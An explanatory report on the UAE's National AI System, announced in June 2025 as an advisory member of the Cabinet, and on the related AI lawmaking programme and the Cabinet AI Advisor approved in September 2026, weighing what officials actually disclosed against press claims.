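# The UAE's National AI System as an advisory member of the Cabinet

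## What was announced in June 2025

On Friday 20 June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced the National Artificial Intelligence System, or National AI System. He wrote that from January 2026 it would be an "advisory member" of the Cabinet, of the Ministerial Development Council (which reviews proposals before they reach the Cabinet) and of the boards of federal entities and government companies.

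Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced the AI system's advisory role in a post on X about a government reshuffle, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. In the same post he created a Ministry of Foreign Trade, put Thani Al Zeyoudi in charge of it, and added tourism to the name of the Ministry of Economy. He said the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, had approved all of these changes. The official English version is Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, which covers the AI system in a single sentence of fewer than seventy words. Aletihad's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes to UAE government* (2025), which reproduces the report of the state news agency WAM, has practically the same sentence and nothing more on the subject.

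### The bodies it names

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own government alongside the federal one. The Cabinet, formally the Council of Ministers, is the chief executive body of the federal government. It consists of the federal ministers and is chaired by the Prime Minister. By custom, the ruler of Dubai is Prime Minister, though the constitution does not require this. The Cabinet reports to the President and the Federal Supreme Council.

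In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The Dubai Media Office's notice, *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, lists Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, as the council's chairman. The office says the renamed council reviews the policies, laws and strategies that federal entities submit and makes recommendations on them to the Cabinet. It also supervises projects that spread the use of AI through federal operations.

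"Federal entities" are the authorities and agencies of the federal government. The term "government companies" is less clear. A government company is one that a government owns or controls, but in the UAE the individual emirates own many of the largest. Dubai owns the airline Emirates, for example, and Abu Dhabi owns the oil company ADNOC. The official English sentence puts "federal" before "entities" but not before "companies". Sheikh Mohammed was announcing changes to the federal government, so he more likely meant only federally owned companies. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated page *National Artificial Intelligence System* has "all federal, ministerial, and government company boards", which is no clearer. Neither office attached a list of the boards, so there is no official count of the seats the system was to occupy.

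A federal entity draws up a policy, the ministerial council reviews it and the Cabinet decides on it. A system that advises the entity's board, the ministerial council and the Cabinet could therefore give advice on the same policy at all three stages. If it misjudged the policy during drafting, ministers might later hear the same misjudgement and take it for a second opinion. This could happen if one system serves every body, but the official sentence does not specify whether that is the case or each body has its own.

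The system is also distinct from the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, who has held that post since October 2017. The UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* describes him as the first minister in the world with this portfolio. The government added the digital economy and remote work to his duties in July 2020. The official text of June 2025 does not claim that an AI advisory member was a world first, and it does not state any role for Al Olama in running the system.

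### The start date and the four tasks

The sentence gives the start date only as "from January 2026", a little over six months after the announcement. It doesn't specify an order in which the bodies would adopt the system. Read literally, it means they would all start together, although equipping every federal board is a much larger job than equipping a Cabinet room.

The announcement then lists four tasks for the system. The broadest is to "support decision-making in these councils", which would cover anything from summarising a file to recommending how ministers should decide. The phrase matters mainly because it implies that the councils still make the decisions, with the system's help.

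The next task is to "conduct real-time analyses of their decisions". This is more specific, and it is odd that the system would analyse the councils' decisions rather than their proposals or options. It could forecast a decision's effects while ministers are still discussing it, or assess the decision once they have made it. The two available translations suggest rather different systems. "Real-time" favours a forecast, which would require access to the discussion as it happens, or at least to the papers being discussed. But The National translated the same words as "immediate analyses", which would also fit a report delivered an hour after the meeting.

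The system is also to provide "technical advice". In a Cabinet, this probably means specialist advice of the kind that economists, engineers or lawyers give, which need not be about technology. The remaining task, to "enhance the efficiency of government policies", is a result the government hopes for rather than an activity it could assign to software. The announcement gives no measure of efficiency, so nobody could use it to check whether the system had achieved that result.

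All four tasks refer to "these councils", a term that in English would not normally include company boards. In Arabic, however, *majlis* can mean either a council or a board, so the phrase most likely covers all the bodies on the list.

### One post, several translations

The English versions differ because the translators made different choices. In the version of the post that Gulf Today printed, the system "will be approved" instead of "adopted". *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed announces changes to UAE ministries*, from the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8, differs more, changing both the system's name and the strength of its role.

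| Publication | Name in English | Status or role |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai Media Office | National Artificial Intelligence System | "adopted as an advisory member" |
| The National | National Artificial Intelligence System | "adopted as an advisory member" |
| Gulf Today | National Artificial Intelligence System | "approved as an advisory member" |
| Dubai Eye 103.8 | National Programme for Artificial Intelligence | "a vital role in decisions" |

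The radio station's phrase "a vital role in decisions" suggests more power than "advisory member" does. Its wording could also lead readers to conclude that the government had given a Cabinet seat to the existing National Program for Artificial Intelligence, also known as BRAIN, which the UAE Government describes as a compilation of resources on advances in AI and robotics. Nothing in the official English text supports that conclusion.

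The word "system" is also ambiguous as a translation. Arabic has *nizam*, a system in the ordinary sense, and *manzuma*, which suggests a set of connected parts and is sometimes translated as "ecosystem". *Nizam* would most naturally suggest one AI product that attends meetings, while *manzuma* could cover a whole arrangement of models, databases and staff, which would make the label "member" much looser. It remains unsettled which word Sheikh Mohammed used in June 2025. Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) uses *nizam*, but for the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI assistants. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) reports that the Advisor was approved in September 2026. Al Bayan's article does not mention the June 2025 announcement, so its choice of word is weak evidence about the earlier one.

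### What an advisory member is

Members of a cabinet or board ordinarily have the right to receive the papers, attend meetings, speak and vote, and they count towards the quorum (the minimum number who must be present for a decision to be valid). An adviser may have some of these rights or none. Sheikh Mohammed called the system an advisory member but did not specify which of these rights it would have.

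The system probably has no vote, since a list of its powers would normally mention one, but the official English text does not use the term "non-voting". The term comes from a newspaper comment of 3 July 2025, The National's *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), which applies it to the boards of federal bodies and government companies and uses "advisory" for the Cabinet. The official sentence does not make this distinction and gives the system the same status in the Cabinet, the council and every board.

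The government also did not disclose the model behind the system, the company that would supply it, or the data it would draw on. Access to data may be the most important of these gaps, because the Cabinet meets in private. A system that sees only published laws and statistics can do little more than a good research service. Access to confidential Cabinet papers would make it much more useful, but it would then matter a great deal who runs the servers and who else can see ministers' questions. The problem is more serious for company boards, because a system with a seat on all of them could reveal one company's plans to another unless someone had built barriers between them.

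The government also did not explain what happens when ministers disagree with the system. They might be free to ignore its advice without comment, or they might have to record their reasons, as some public bodies must when they depart from expert advice. A duty to give reasons would modestly constrain the Cabinet. Without one, the system's influence would depend entirely on whether ministers found its advice persuasive.

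It is unclear how much of the system existed in June 2025. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News wrote that the decision followed "successful trials with the UAE Cabinet", but it gave no date or result for them, and the official text does not mention trials. The Cabinet was already interested in AI tools. In April 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, it approved the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, an AI-supported programme for making laws, but this was not a trial of an adviser in Cabinet meetings.

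A legal instrument could have answered most of these questions, and the UAE issues such instruments for human advisers. In UAE Legislation's *مرسوم اتحادي رقم (12) لسنة 2026* (2026), Federal Decree No. 12 of 2026, the President appoints a named man as an adviser in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs with the rank of minister. Though very short, the decree cites the constitution and the 1972 law on the powers of ministries and ministers, and records the Cabinet's approval. It makes the Minister of Cabinet Affairs responsible for carrying out the appointment and requires publication in the Official Gazette.

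No comparable decree or Cabinet resolution for the National AI System has been found. One may exist, either unpublished or hard to find on the government's legislation portal. The government may also have thought a decree unnecessary because ministers' other software doesn't need a formal appointment. That would be reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the system a "member". For now, its status as an advisory member rests on the Prime Minister's statement, and what that status means in law is unknown.

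## The AI lawmaking programme approved two months earlier

The government has published much more about an AI programme it began two months before this announcement. On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, a planned system that uses AI to help draft, review and track laws. It also created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build the system, in the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, the staff who prepare the Cabinet's business. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the new office leads the design and coordinates the work with federal authorities, the emirates and private companies. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* reports that its director is Asma Al Nabouda.

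The UAE had just overhauled much of its federal law. Argaam's *إطلاق منظومة تشريعية ذكية* (2025) reproduces a government statement that it had updated more than 80 percent of federal laws in the previous four years. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's Secretary-General, put the share at 90 percent in January 2026. She described the overhaul as groundwork for the ecosystem, so it does not show what the ecosystem can do.

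The government argued for using AI mostly as a way to maintain existing regulations. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes a briefing in May 2025 for more than 120 federal and local officials. The General Secretariat told them that the number of regulations had grown significantly and that some duplicated or overlapped with others, which made them extremely hard to monitor and update.

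### How the system would work

The programme relies on a database of the country's law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, the plan covers federal law, the laws of each emirate, and the separate civil and commercial rules of two financial free zones, the DIFC in Dubai and ADGM in Abu Dhabi. The Cabinet also wants to link the laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. An official looking up a licensing rule could then see how judges had interpreted it, which agency applied it and which service applicants used.

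The system would then use large-scale data to track what Sheikh Mohammed called the "daily impact of laws on our people and economy". If company registrations rose after a new company law, daily data would show the rise quickly, but not whether the law or something else, such as cheaper credit, had caused it. To find the cause, analysts need a comparison, for instance with firms that the law doesn't cover. The Cabinet did not describe how the system would make one.

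A third function is to monitor foreign legislation in real time and assess its relevance to the UAE. Sheikh Mohammed said the system would have links to leading research centres and that the government would adapt foreign practice to the country's circumstances. Much of this work is reading and summarising large amounts of text, which current language models do well.

The system would also look for gaps and inconsistencies in the UAE's own law. Inconsistencies are probably easier to find. If two laws require companies to keep the same records for different periods, software can compare the two texts, which are both in the database. A gap might be a new kind of business that no law mentions, and the system would need information from outside the laws themselves to detect it.

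The system would use all this to propose amendments regularly. The statement that Argaam reproduced gives the most detail on how this would work, and lists new lawmaking roles: a legislative researcher, a legislative editor and a legislative monitor. These roles would be supported by agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one request. The government also planned online platforms where people could discuss laws and help develop them. Human legislators would still approve and issue every law.

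At the May briefing, the General Secretariat added two features that go beyond research and drafting. One would simulate a regulation's impact before the government issues it. Governments already do this for taxes and benefits by applying a proposed rule to a sample of household records and adding up who gains and loses. This works well for arithmetic rules, but it is much less reliable when the effect depends on how people change their behaviour or how a judge interprets a word like "reasonable". The General Secretariat did not say which kinds of law it hoped to simulate.

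The General Secretariat also hoped to use the ecosystem for enforcement, connecting it directly to government databases to "automatically achieve legislative compliance". For example, a licensing system might refuse applications that broke a new rule as soon as the rule took effect. That would save time, but a mistake in turning the rule into code would affect every applicant at once.

In January 2026 the government combined these parts in a white paper, launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The General Secretariat wrote it with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its central idea is a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin", which UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes as a live digital version of the whole regulatory system. Engineers use "digital twin" to mean a computer model of a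 machine, such as a jet engine, that sensors on the real machine keep up to date. Nobody has equations for a society's response to a law that are as good as those for the physics of an engine.

The white paper also sets out a procedure for proposing, evaluating, piloting and deploying new uses of AI in regulation, which suggests that much of the piloting was still to come. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* calls the paper a road map. PwC is the government's strategic partner in designing the ecosystem, so the white paper is better evidence of what the ecosystem's builders intend than of how well it works.

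Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the government carries out the plan. The white paper partly addresses this concern with a principle that puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". This priority is slightly at odds with the government's publicity, whose most prominent promise has been speed.

### The figure of 70 percent

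The Cabinet said in April 2025 that the system "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent" by reducing the time and effort needed to research, draft, evaluate and enact laws. It did not say how long the process took at the time or how it had arrived at the figure.

The 70 percent figure can be read in two ways. If lawmaking takes 70 percent less time, a 26-week process shrinks to about eight weeks. If it runs at 1.7 times its old speed, the same process still takes about 15 weeks. The first reading fits better with the May briefing, where the General Secretariat spoke of shortening the cycle "from months to weeks". Because the promise is "up to" 70 percent, one quick amendment could meet the target even if the average law took as long as before.

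Cutting the whole cycle by 70 percent would be difficult because AI can shorten only some of the stages. An ordinary federal bill goes from the Cabinet to the Federal National Council, a consultative assembly, and then to the President and the Federal Supreme Council for approval. If a bill took ten months, for example, and spent four of them in the stages after the Cabinet, eliminating all the earlier work would save only 60 percent of the time. To reach 70 percent, the government would have to speed up the later stages too, unless they already took up no more than 30 percent of the time.

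The trade newsletter Middle East AI News has reported the figure repeatedly, first in *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* and later in pieces including *UAE deploys AI system to dramatically improve performance*. It described the figure first as a forecast, then as a result, then as a forecast again, while the official wording remained a forecast or a target.

| Date | Publication | Wording |
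|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dubai Media Office | "will accelerate", by up to 70 percent |
| April 2025 | Middle East AI News | "The government expects" up to 70 percent |
| June 2025 | Middle East AI News | "demonstrated its effectiveness by accelerating legislative processes by 70 percent" |
| Between June 2025 and January 2026 | Middle East AI News | "aims to accelerate", by 70 percent |
| January 2026 | Middle East AI News | "whilst accelerating", by up to 70 percent |
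| November 2026 | Al Bayan, reporting Al Hammadi | "targets" up to 70 percent (from the Arabic) |

The June 2025 version is almost certainly wrong. It appeared less than ten weeks after the Cabinet approved the programme and less than six weeks after 12 May, when UAE Legislation was still reporting that the ecosystem "will be designed and built". In that time, nobody could have built it, put a fair number of laws through it and compared the results with a process that normally takes months. The newsletter also dropped the words "up to", which turned a maximum into a plain result. It cited no measurement. According to a note at the foot of the article, the newsletter wrote and edited it with the assistance of AI, which may explain the error.

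The government does not appear to have published any measurement since. A useful one would compare the average time from first proposal to publication before and after the system came into use, for laws of similar length and difficulty. The laws would need to be similar because a government that has just updated 90 percent of its legislation may mostly pass short amendments for some years, and these would go through faster with or without AI.

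There may not yet have been anything to measure. In Davos in January 2026, Al Hammadi said the government "is currently developing" the ecosystem. Three months later, Middle East AI News listed it among systems "already embedded in federal decision-making" but gave no source. But Al Bayan reported on 20 November 2026 that Al Hammadi, in a speech during Dubai Future Week, had said the government was still developing the system and hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists.

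Nineteen months after the Cabinet's approval, the official position was that the ecosystem was unfinished and that 70 percent was a target. Staff in the General Secretariat may well have been using parts of it by then, since a database of laws is useful long before it is connected to every court and ministry. But Al Bayan's report of the speech does not mention a law that the system had helped to write. Al Hammadi's practical example was driverless vehicles, which the government had tested through its Regulations Lab, a separate scheme for trying out technologies that existing law blocks or does not cover.

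### The supposed link to the National AI System

Middle East AI News also makes two claims that would tie the lawmaking programme closely to the National AI System. It reports successful trials with the Cabinet, and it says the adviser would draw on the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, which maps federal and local laws, court rulings and procedures.

No official source appears to confirm either claim. The Dubai Media Office's English version of the June announcement does not mention a trial, a legislative database or the Regulatory Intelligence Office, and neither does the Abu Dhabi Media Office's short description of the National AI System. The ecosystem the Cabinet described in April was to be a tool for the people who prepare and maintain laws. The Cabinet did not say it would advise ministers during their meetings, although its analyses could reach the Cabinet in the usual papers.

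The claim about trials probably began as a confusion between the two programmes. The newsletter wrote in June that the Cabinet had "introduced a new AI advisor in April", but it was the lawmaking programme that the Cabinet approved that month. The same article links to the newsletter's earlier coverage of that programme, whose title calls it an "AI reg advisor". Without "reg", a planned system for reviewing regulations could easily be mistaken for an adviser that ministers had already tried. The article's account of the technology behind the National AI System also suggests this confusion, because the research centres and the unified legislative map both come from Sheikh Mohammed's description of the ecosystem in April.

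The Cabinet could still have tested an AI tool without announcing it, and the newsletter may have had a source it did not name.

The claim about the database is more plausible as a design choice, since an adviser on federal policy would need to know the existing law and the government would have little reason to build two legislative databases. But the National AI System was due to start in January 2026, the same month Al Hammadi described the ecosystem as still in development, so at best it could have used an early version.

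In September 2026, the Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, whose work includes analysing legislation. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* does not mention the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem or the National AI System, so it leaves the connection unexplained. According to the office, the Advisor bases its recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources". The legislative database could be one of those sources, but the government has not published the list.

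## From the January 2026 start date to the Cabinet AI Advisor

The government does not appear to have announced that the National AI System started work in January 2026. The Cabinet met on 5 January and reviewed Sheikh Mohammed's 20 years as Prime Minister. The official summary, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*, includes the appointment of an AI minister in 2017 and the opening of the Regulatory Intelligence Office in 2025 in its passage on AI. The summary contains nothing about an AI adviser joining the Cabinet that month.

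The system is also missing from summaries of meetings over the next few months. On 7 January the Ministerial Development Council discussed education, healthcare and tourism, according to UAE Cabinet's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Development Council reviews updates* (2026). On 23 February it discussed nutrition, family businesses and tax, according to Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Development Council meeting to review government policies* (2026). On 29 March the Cabinet reviewed the performance of several federal boards and councils, including those of the UAE Space Agency and the Capital Market Authority. The boards should have had an AI member for almost three months by then, but Dubai Media Office did not mention one. In April the Ministerial Development Council discussed the Federal National Council's recommendations on AI policy, but UAE Cabinet's *Ministerial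 Development Council reviews results of implementing government programmes, initiatives* (2026) does not mention the system.

These summaries are selective, and none has been found for a Cabinet meeting between 5 January and 29 March. They also name only the most senior people present, so the AI system's absence from the lists of attendees means little. The silence is still some evidence that the system had not yet attended a meeting, because the government usually publicises its AI firsts. By late March the country was in what Sheikh Mohammed called "exceptional circumstances", and the Cabinet was praising the armed forces for defending it. A security crisis could have delayed the system, though officials do not seem to have given that as a reason.

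Less evidence is available about the boards. In April 2026 the Cabinet reconstituted the board of Emirates Development Bank, which the federal government owns. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists the chairman and nine members, all of them people. Such a list might leave out an advisory member, so the bank could still have had an AI adviser. None of these official accounts names a federal body or government company with an AI adviser. Other boards may have mentioned one in an annual report or on their websites.

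Two publications describe the system as if it were in place. In April 2026 Middle East AI News wrote that it had been "deployed" on all federal boards from January, but did not name a board, a meeting or an official. The newsletter was most likely restating the June 2025 announcement, because it had already used the word "deployment" in an article that probably dates from 2025, before the system was due to start. An undated Abu Dhabi Media Office page says the system "is an advisory member" of the boards. This page carries more weight because it is official, but the office could have written it from the announcement alone.

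### Agentic AI across the government

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed set the federal government the much larger goal of running half of its sectors, services and operations on agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said AI models could already carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". Sheikh Mansour oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it. Dubai Media Office listed earlier steps that the plan built on, from online government services to the appointment of the AI minister, but did not include the National AI System, which was supposed to have been at work in the Cabinet for three months.

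It will be hard to tell whether the government has reached half, because the official text does not specify how to measure it. Federal entities offered 1,633 digital services in 2025. If services are counted, converting 817 of them would meet the target even if hardly anyone used those 817. Counting transactions would give a different answer. The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to overstate progress.

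Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council a few days later as part of the same plan. In May the Cabinet approved a framework for dividing up the work, described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Every ministry and federal entity forms a team under its minister or head, sets targets and chooses indicators to measure progress. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. The government launched its first AI agents the same month, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI agents across government to automate public services*.

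In June Sheikh Mohammed created the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, as chairman. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it takes over the work of the UAE Data Office, Al Olama's AI office and the telecommunications regulator's digital government arm. The authority reports directly to the Cabinet, manages data sharing between federal entities and sets standards for their use of AI. Dubai Media Office did not list the National AI System among the authority's duties, although the authority would be an obvious body to run an AI adviser for the whole government.

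Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August to launch the programme's "strategic track". According to Middle East AI News, the track uses AI in policymaking and long-term planning under the principle "human leads, AI enables". This principle is more cautious than April's promise of autonomous decision-making, though it leaves unclear which steps a person must take.

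### The Cabinet AI Advisor

On 2 September 2026, at its first meeting of the new government season, the Cabinet approved "the launch and rollout" of the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office gave a much fuller account of it than of the National AI System.

The Advisor has 32 specialised AI advisors, which analyse the programmes, policies and legislation that come before the Cabinet. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, calls them "AI assistants", a term closer to the Arabic. The government is also introducing agentic AI in the ministerial council.

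The advisors assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects and compare it with good practice in other countries. 24.ae's Arabic report *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) adds that this comparison includes the results of foreign practice. The advisors then consider how the proposal fits the UAE's national priorities. The technology site tbreak (2026), relaying reports from The National and the state news agency, adds that the Advisor connects new proposals to relevant past Cabinet decisions.

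The Advisor then makes recommendations based on its approved sources. A fixed list helps officials check where a recommendation came from and keeps out unreliable material. It could also keep out research critical of a policy, depending on who draws up the list. The government has not disclosed who does.

After the Cabinet makes a decision, the Advisor works with ministers "24 hours a day" to follow up on how the government carries it out. This may be its most useful task. The Cabinet has issued about 16,000 resolutions in 20 years, or roughly 15 a week, and software is well suited to tracking which ones a ministry has yet to implement. But the Advisor would need regular reports from the ministries, and it could easily record a decision as complete when a ministry had done little more than announce it.

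The office also said that the Advisor is based on principles that protect the confidentiality of Cabinet business and that it meets the UAE's cybersecurity standards. This suggests that the Advisor will have access to unpublished proposals, a point the June 2025 announcement left open. But the office did not publish the principles, name the company or companies behind the models, or say where the system runs.

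It also did not explain how the 32 advisors divide the work. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert whom 24.ae interviewed, suggested that some could study a policy's cost while others looked at jobs, families or the environment. They could do this at the same time, whereas civil servants often pass a file from one team to the next. But if all 32 use the same underlying model, they will probably share many of its mistakes, so agreement among them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent experts.

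### An illustration: driverless cars

At the meeting where it approved the Advisor, the Cabinet also approved a resolution on autonomous vehicles. The resolution sets rules for inspecting, registering and licensing them, and procedures for testing new vehicle technology. The following only illustrates how the Advisor might handle such a proposal. There is no evidence that it examined this one.

The advisors would begin with the draft resolution and the ministry's supporting papers. For the financial assessment, they might compare the cost of inspectors and test sites with the income from licence fees. For the economic assessment, they could compare new investment by driverless taxi companies with the work that human drivers would lose. The social assessment would cover road injuries and the benefits for people who cannot drive.

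The environmental assessment could test the Cabinet's expectation that the resolution will encourage technologies that reduce pollution and congestion. Driverless taxis add traffic when they travel empty between passengers, so a good analysis would estimate the number of empty trips. It might conclude that the benefit depends on how many people share rides or give up their own cars.

The advisors would then look at licensing rules abroad and the crash records of cars that operate under them. They could also use local evidence, because companies already run driverless taxis in Dubai and on Yas Island in Abu Dhabi. They might find a relevant past decision in the national policy on electric vehicles, whose results the Cabinet reviewed in May. The number of public charging stations had risen from 360 in 2021 to 1,200 in 2025, and the advisors could estimate whether that was enough for a large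 driverless fleet.

The system might recommend approving the resolution on condition that operators report every crash. If the list of approved sources included the operators' own safety reports but no police or hospital records, the advice would depend on figures from companies that want licences. The system would also have to keep the draft confidential, since a company that saw the licence conditions early could prepare before its competitors.

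If ministers approved the resolution, the Advisor would then follow up on it. It might check whether the inspectors had started work and how many vehicles had licences, and alert the minister if the testing procedures were late.

### The system for issuing decisions

The Cabinet also approved "a system to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", which seems to go beyond advice. Agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor are to support the system, which is meant to keep the government's work going and make decisions quickly. Dubai Media Office's one-sentence description does not explain what ministers do and what they leave to the AI.

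The system could be largely clerical. Ministers would decide in a meeting as before, and AI would prepare the final text, check it against existing decisions and send it for signature. The Cabinet may also want to decide more business between meetings. The Advisor would send its recommendation to ministers, and each would reply remotely. That would fit the aim of continuity and Sheikh Mohammed's remark that the government's "decisions are continuous". A much more radical system would issue routine decisions by itself under rules ministers had set in advance. For example, it might extend a committee's term without any minister reviewing the case.

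The official wording does not rule out any of these possibilities. The April plan promises autonomous decision-making, which makes the radical version conceivable. The Arabic is milder, since 24.ae has "assistant" AI where the English has "agentic". Its word for the system, *nizam*, can also mean a set of rules, so the Cabinet may have approved a procedure that uses AI, with no new software beyond the Advisor.

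Abdelnour, who was not speaking for the government, told 24.ae that faster analysis does not transfer sovereign decisions to the system and that people remain accountable for the final decision. In 2025 the government promised human approval of laws, but it does not appear to have promised the same for every Cabinet decision.

A clerical system or remote approval by ministers is more likely than automatic decisions, given the word "supported" and the August principle that humans lead. But remote approval could still give the AI considerable influence if the Cabinet treated silence as consent, as some organisations do when they circulate a proposal in writing. A recommendation from the Advisor could then become a decision because busy ministers had let the deadline pass. Requiring a minimum number of ministers to actively approve each decision would prevent this.

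### The Advisor's first three months

By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have named any proposal that the Advisor had analysed. The ministerial council met a week after the approval and discussed the next phase of the agentic AI project. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) lists several AI initiatives from that meeting, but not the Advisor.

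Sheikh Mohammed had said in September that the Government Annual Meetings of 8 to 10 November would review how government bodies were using AI. The ministerial council met during the event and reviewed the progress of the government's AI and digital projects, according to Emarat Al Youm's *برئاسة منصور بن زايد* (2026). The President's message, according to the headline of Al Amir's *UAE President* (2026), was that security and sovereignty remained the top priorities.

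On 23 November Al Gergawi presented Mira, an AI assistant meant to improve public services. It is due in March, according to Al Nowais (2026) in *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services*. Two days later the government launched FedAI, as described in The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Federal entities will use the platform to build and run AI agents on government-controlled infrastructure, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). Seventeen partners had joined the effort by 27 November, and Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, still gives the target as half of government operations within two years.

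### Whether the Advisor is the National AI System

The Advisor does much of what Sheikh Mohammed promised in June 2025, and for two of the same bodies.

| | National AI System | Cabinet AI Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2025 | September 2026 |
| Start | From January 2026 | Cabinet approved the launch on 2 September 2026 |
| Bodies | Cabinet, ministerial council, boards of federal entities and government companies | Cabinet and ministerial council |
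| Status | "advisory member" | A system that supports the Cabinet's work, with no mention of membership |
| Components | Not disclosed | 32 specialised AI advisors |
| Work on decisions | "real-time analyses" | Analysis beforehand, follow-up afterwards |

No official text appears to connect the National AI System to the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office presented the Advisor as a new step, and Al Bayan was still calling it new on 11 September. 24.ae describes the Advisor as an extension of the agentic AI framework of May 2026.

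Middle East AI News does connect them, tracing both to trials in early 2025, but in doing so it repeats its earlier confusion with the lawmaking programme. It cites only Sheikh Mohammed's profile on X.

The Advisor is probably the Cabinet and council part of the 2025 promise, launched about eight months late under a new name. If the National AI System had been advising ministers since January, the government would probably have explained how a second adviser for the same bodies differed from it. The Advisor could also be a separate project that launched before the original system was ready. Outsiders would have trouble telling which explanation is right unless the government said what happened to the original system.

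Neither explanation accounts for the boards, which the September announcement leaves out. FedAI might eventually let federal entities build advisers for their own boards, but these would be separate advisers, and the government has not said it plans to use the platform this way.

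## Arguments for and against an AI adviser in the Cabinet

Few people have written about the Cabinet seat. Most outside criticism of AI in the UAE government concerns the April 2025 lawmaking programme or the April 2026 plan to run half of the federal government on agentic AI. Comment on the National AI System and the Cabinet AI Advisor comes mainly from UAE publications and is mostly favourable. No university researcher, think tank or rights group appears to have published a detailed critique of either system.

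The favourable coverage is weak evidence of support, because UAE media work under state restrictions. A local columnist who thought an AI adviser was a mistake might well avoid the subject. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* refers to the country's limited press freedom. SMEX, a digital rights group, names the UAE among the governments that used the Pegasus spyware against journalists, lawyers and activists. One target was Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender whom the authorities later imprisoned.

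### The case for an adviser

Sheikh Mohammed argues that the Cabinet AI Advisor will produce "faster and more accurate decisions", as Al Amir reported in September 2026. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert, told 24.ae that quicker analysis would also leave officials more time to discuss strategic options.

How much time an AI adviser would save depends on what was slow before. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025), an essay on the lawmaking programme, argues that drafting is rarely the bottleneck. Reaching agreement on a law takes much longer, even within a small ruling elite. An adviser could shorten some of that bargaining. If two ministers disagree about what a subsidy will cost, a good estimate may settle the matter, but it won't help much if they disagree about who should pay.

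The fullest argument for the June 2025 announcement is a comment that The National published two weeks later. In its example, an AI revising a national budget would read 30 years of fiscal policy along with data on public opinion, infrastructure and the environment, then simulate dozens of policy decisions in hours instead of months. The comment is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons as well as people do in many fields, but current models could do much of the reading. The simulations are harder because they depend on how people respond to a policy, and running more of them doesn't make each one more accurate.

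According to the comment, the adviser will also make decisions more transparent, but the government has disclosed little about the adviser itself.

A better argument is that an AI adviser could trace the effects of a decision across sectors. The state news agency made this argument in September 2026 in an article, carried by Al Bayan, that quoted three Emirati experts from a national training programme. One of them, Yasser Al Shehhi, pointed out that a transport policy may affect the economy, infrastructure and the environment. Ministries are organised by sector, so a ministry can easily overlook problems that its policies cause for another ministry. A system that read every ministry's proposals could spot these problems early.

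Governments already deal with this by sending drafts to other ministries for comment. The process is slow, but the officials who comment have a reason to look for problems, since their own budgets may suffer. They also often know things that nobody has written down. An AI adviser would help with this process but would be a poor replacement for it.

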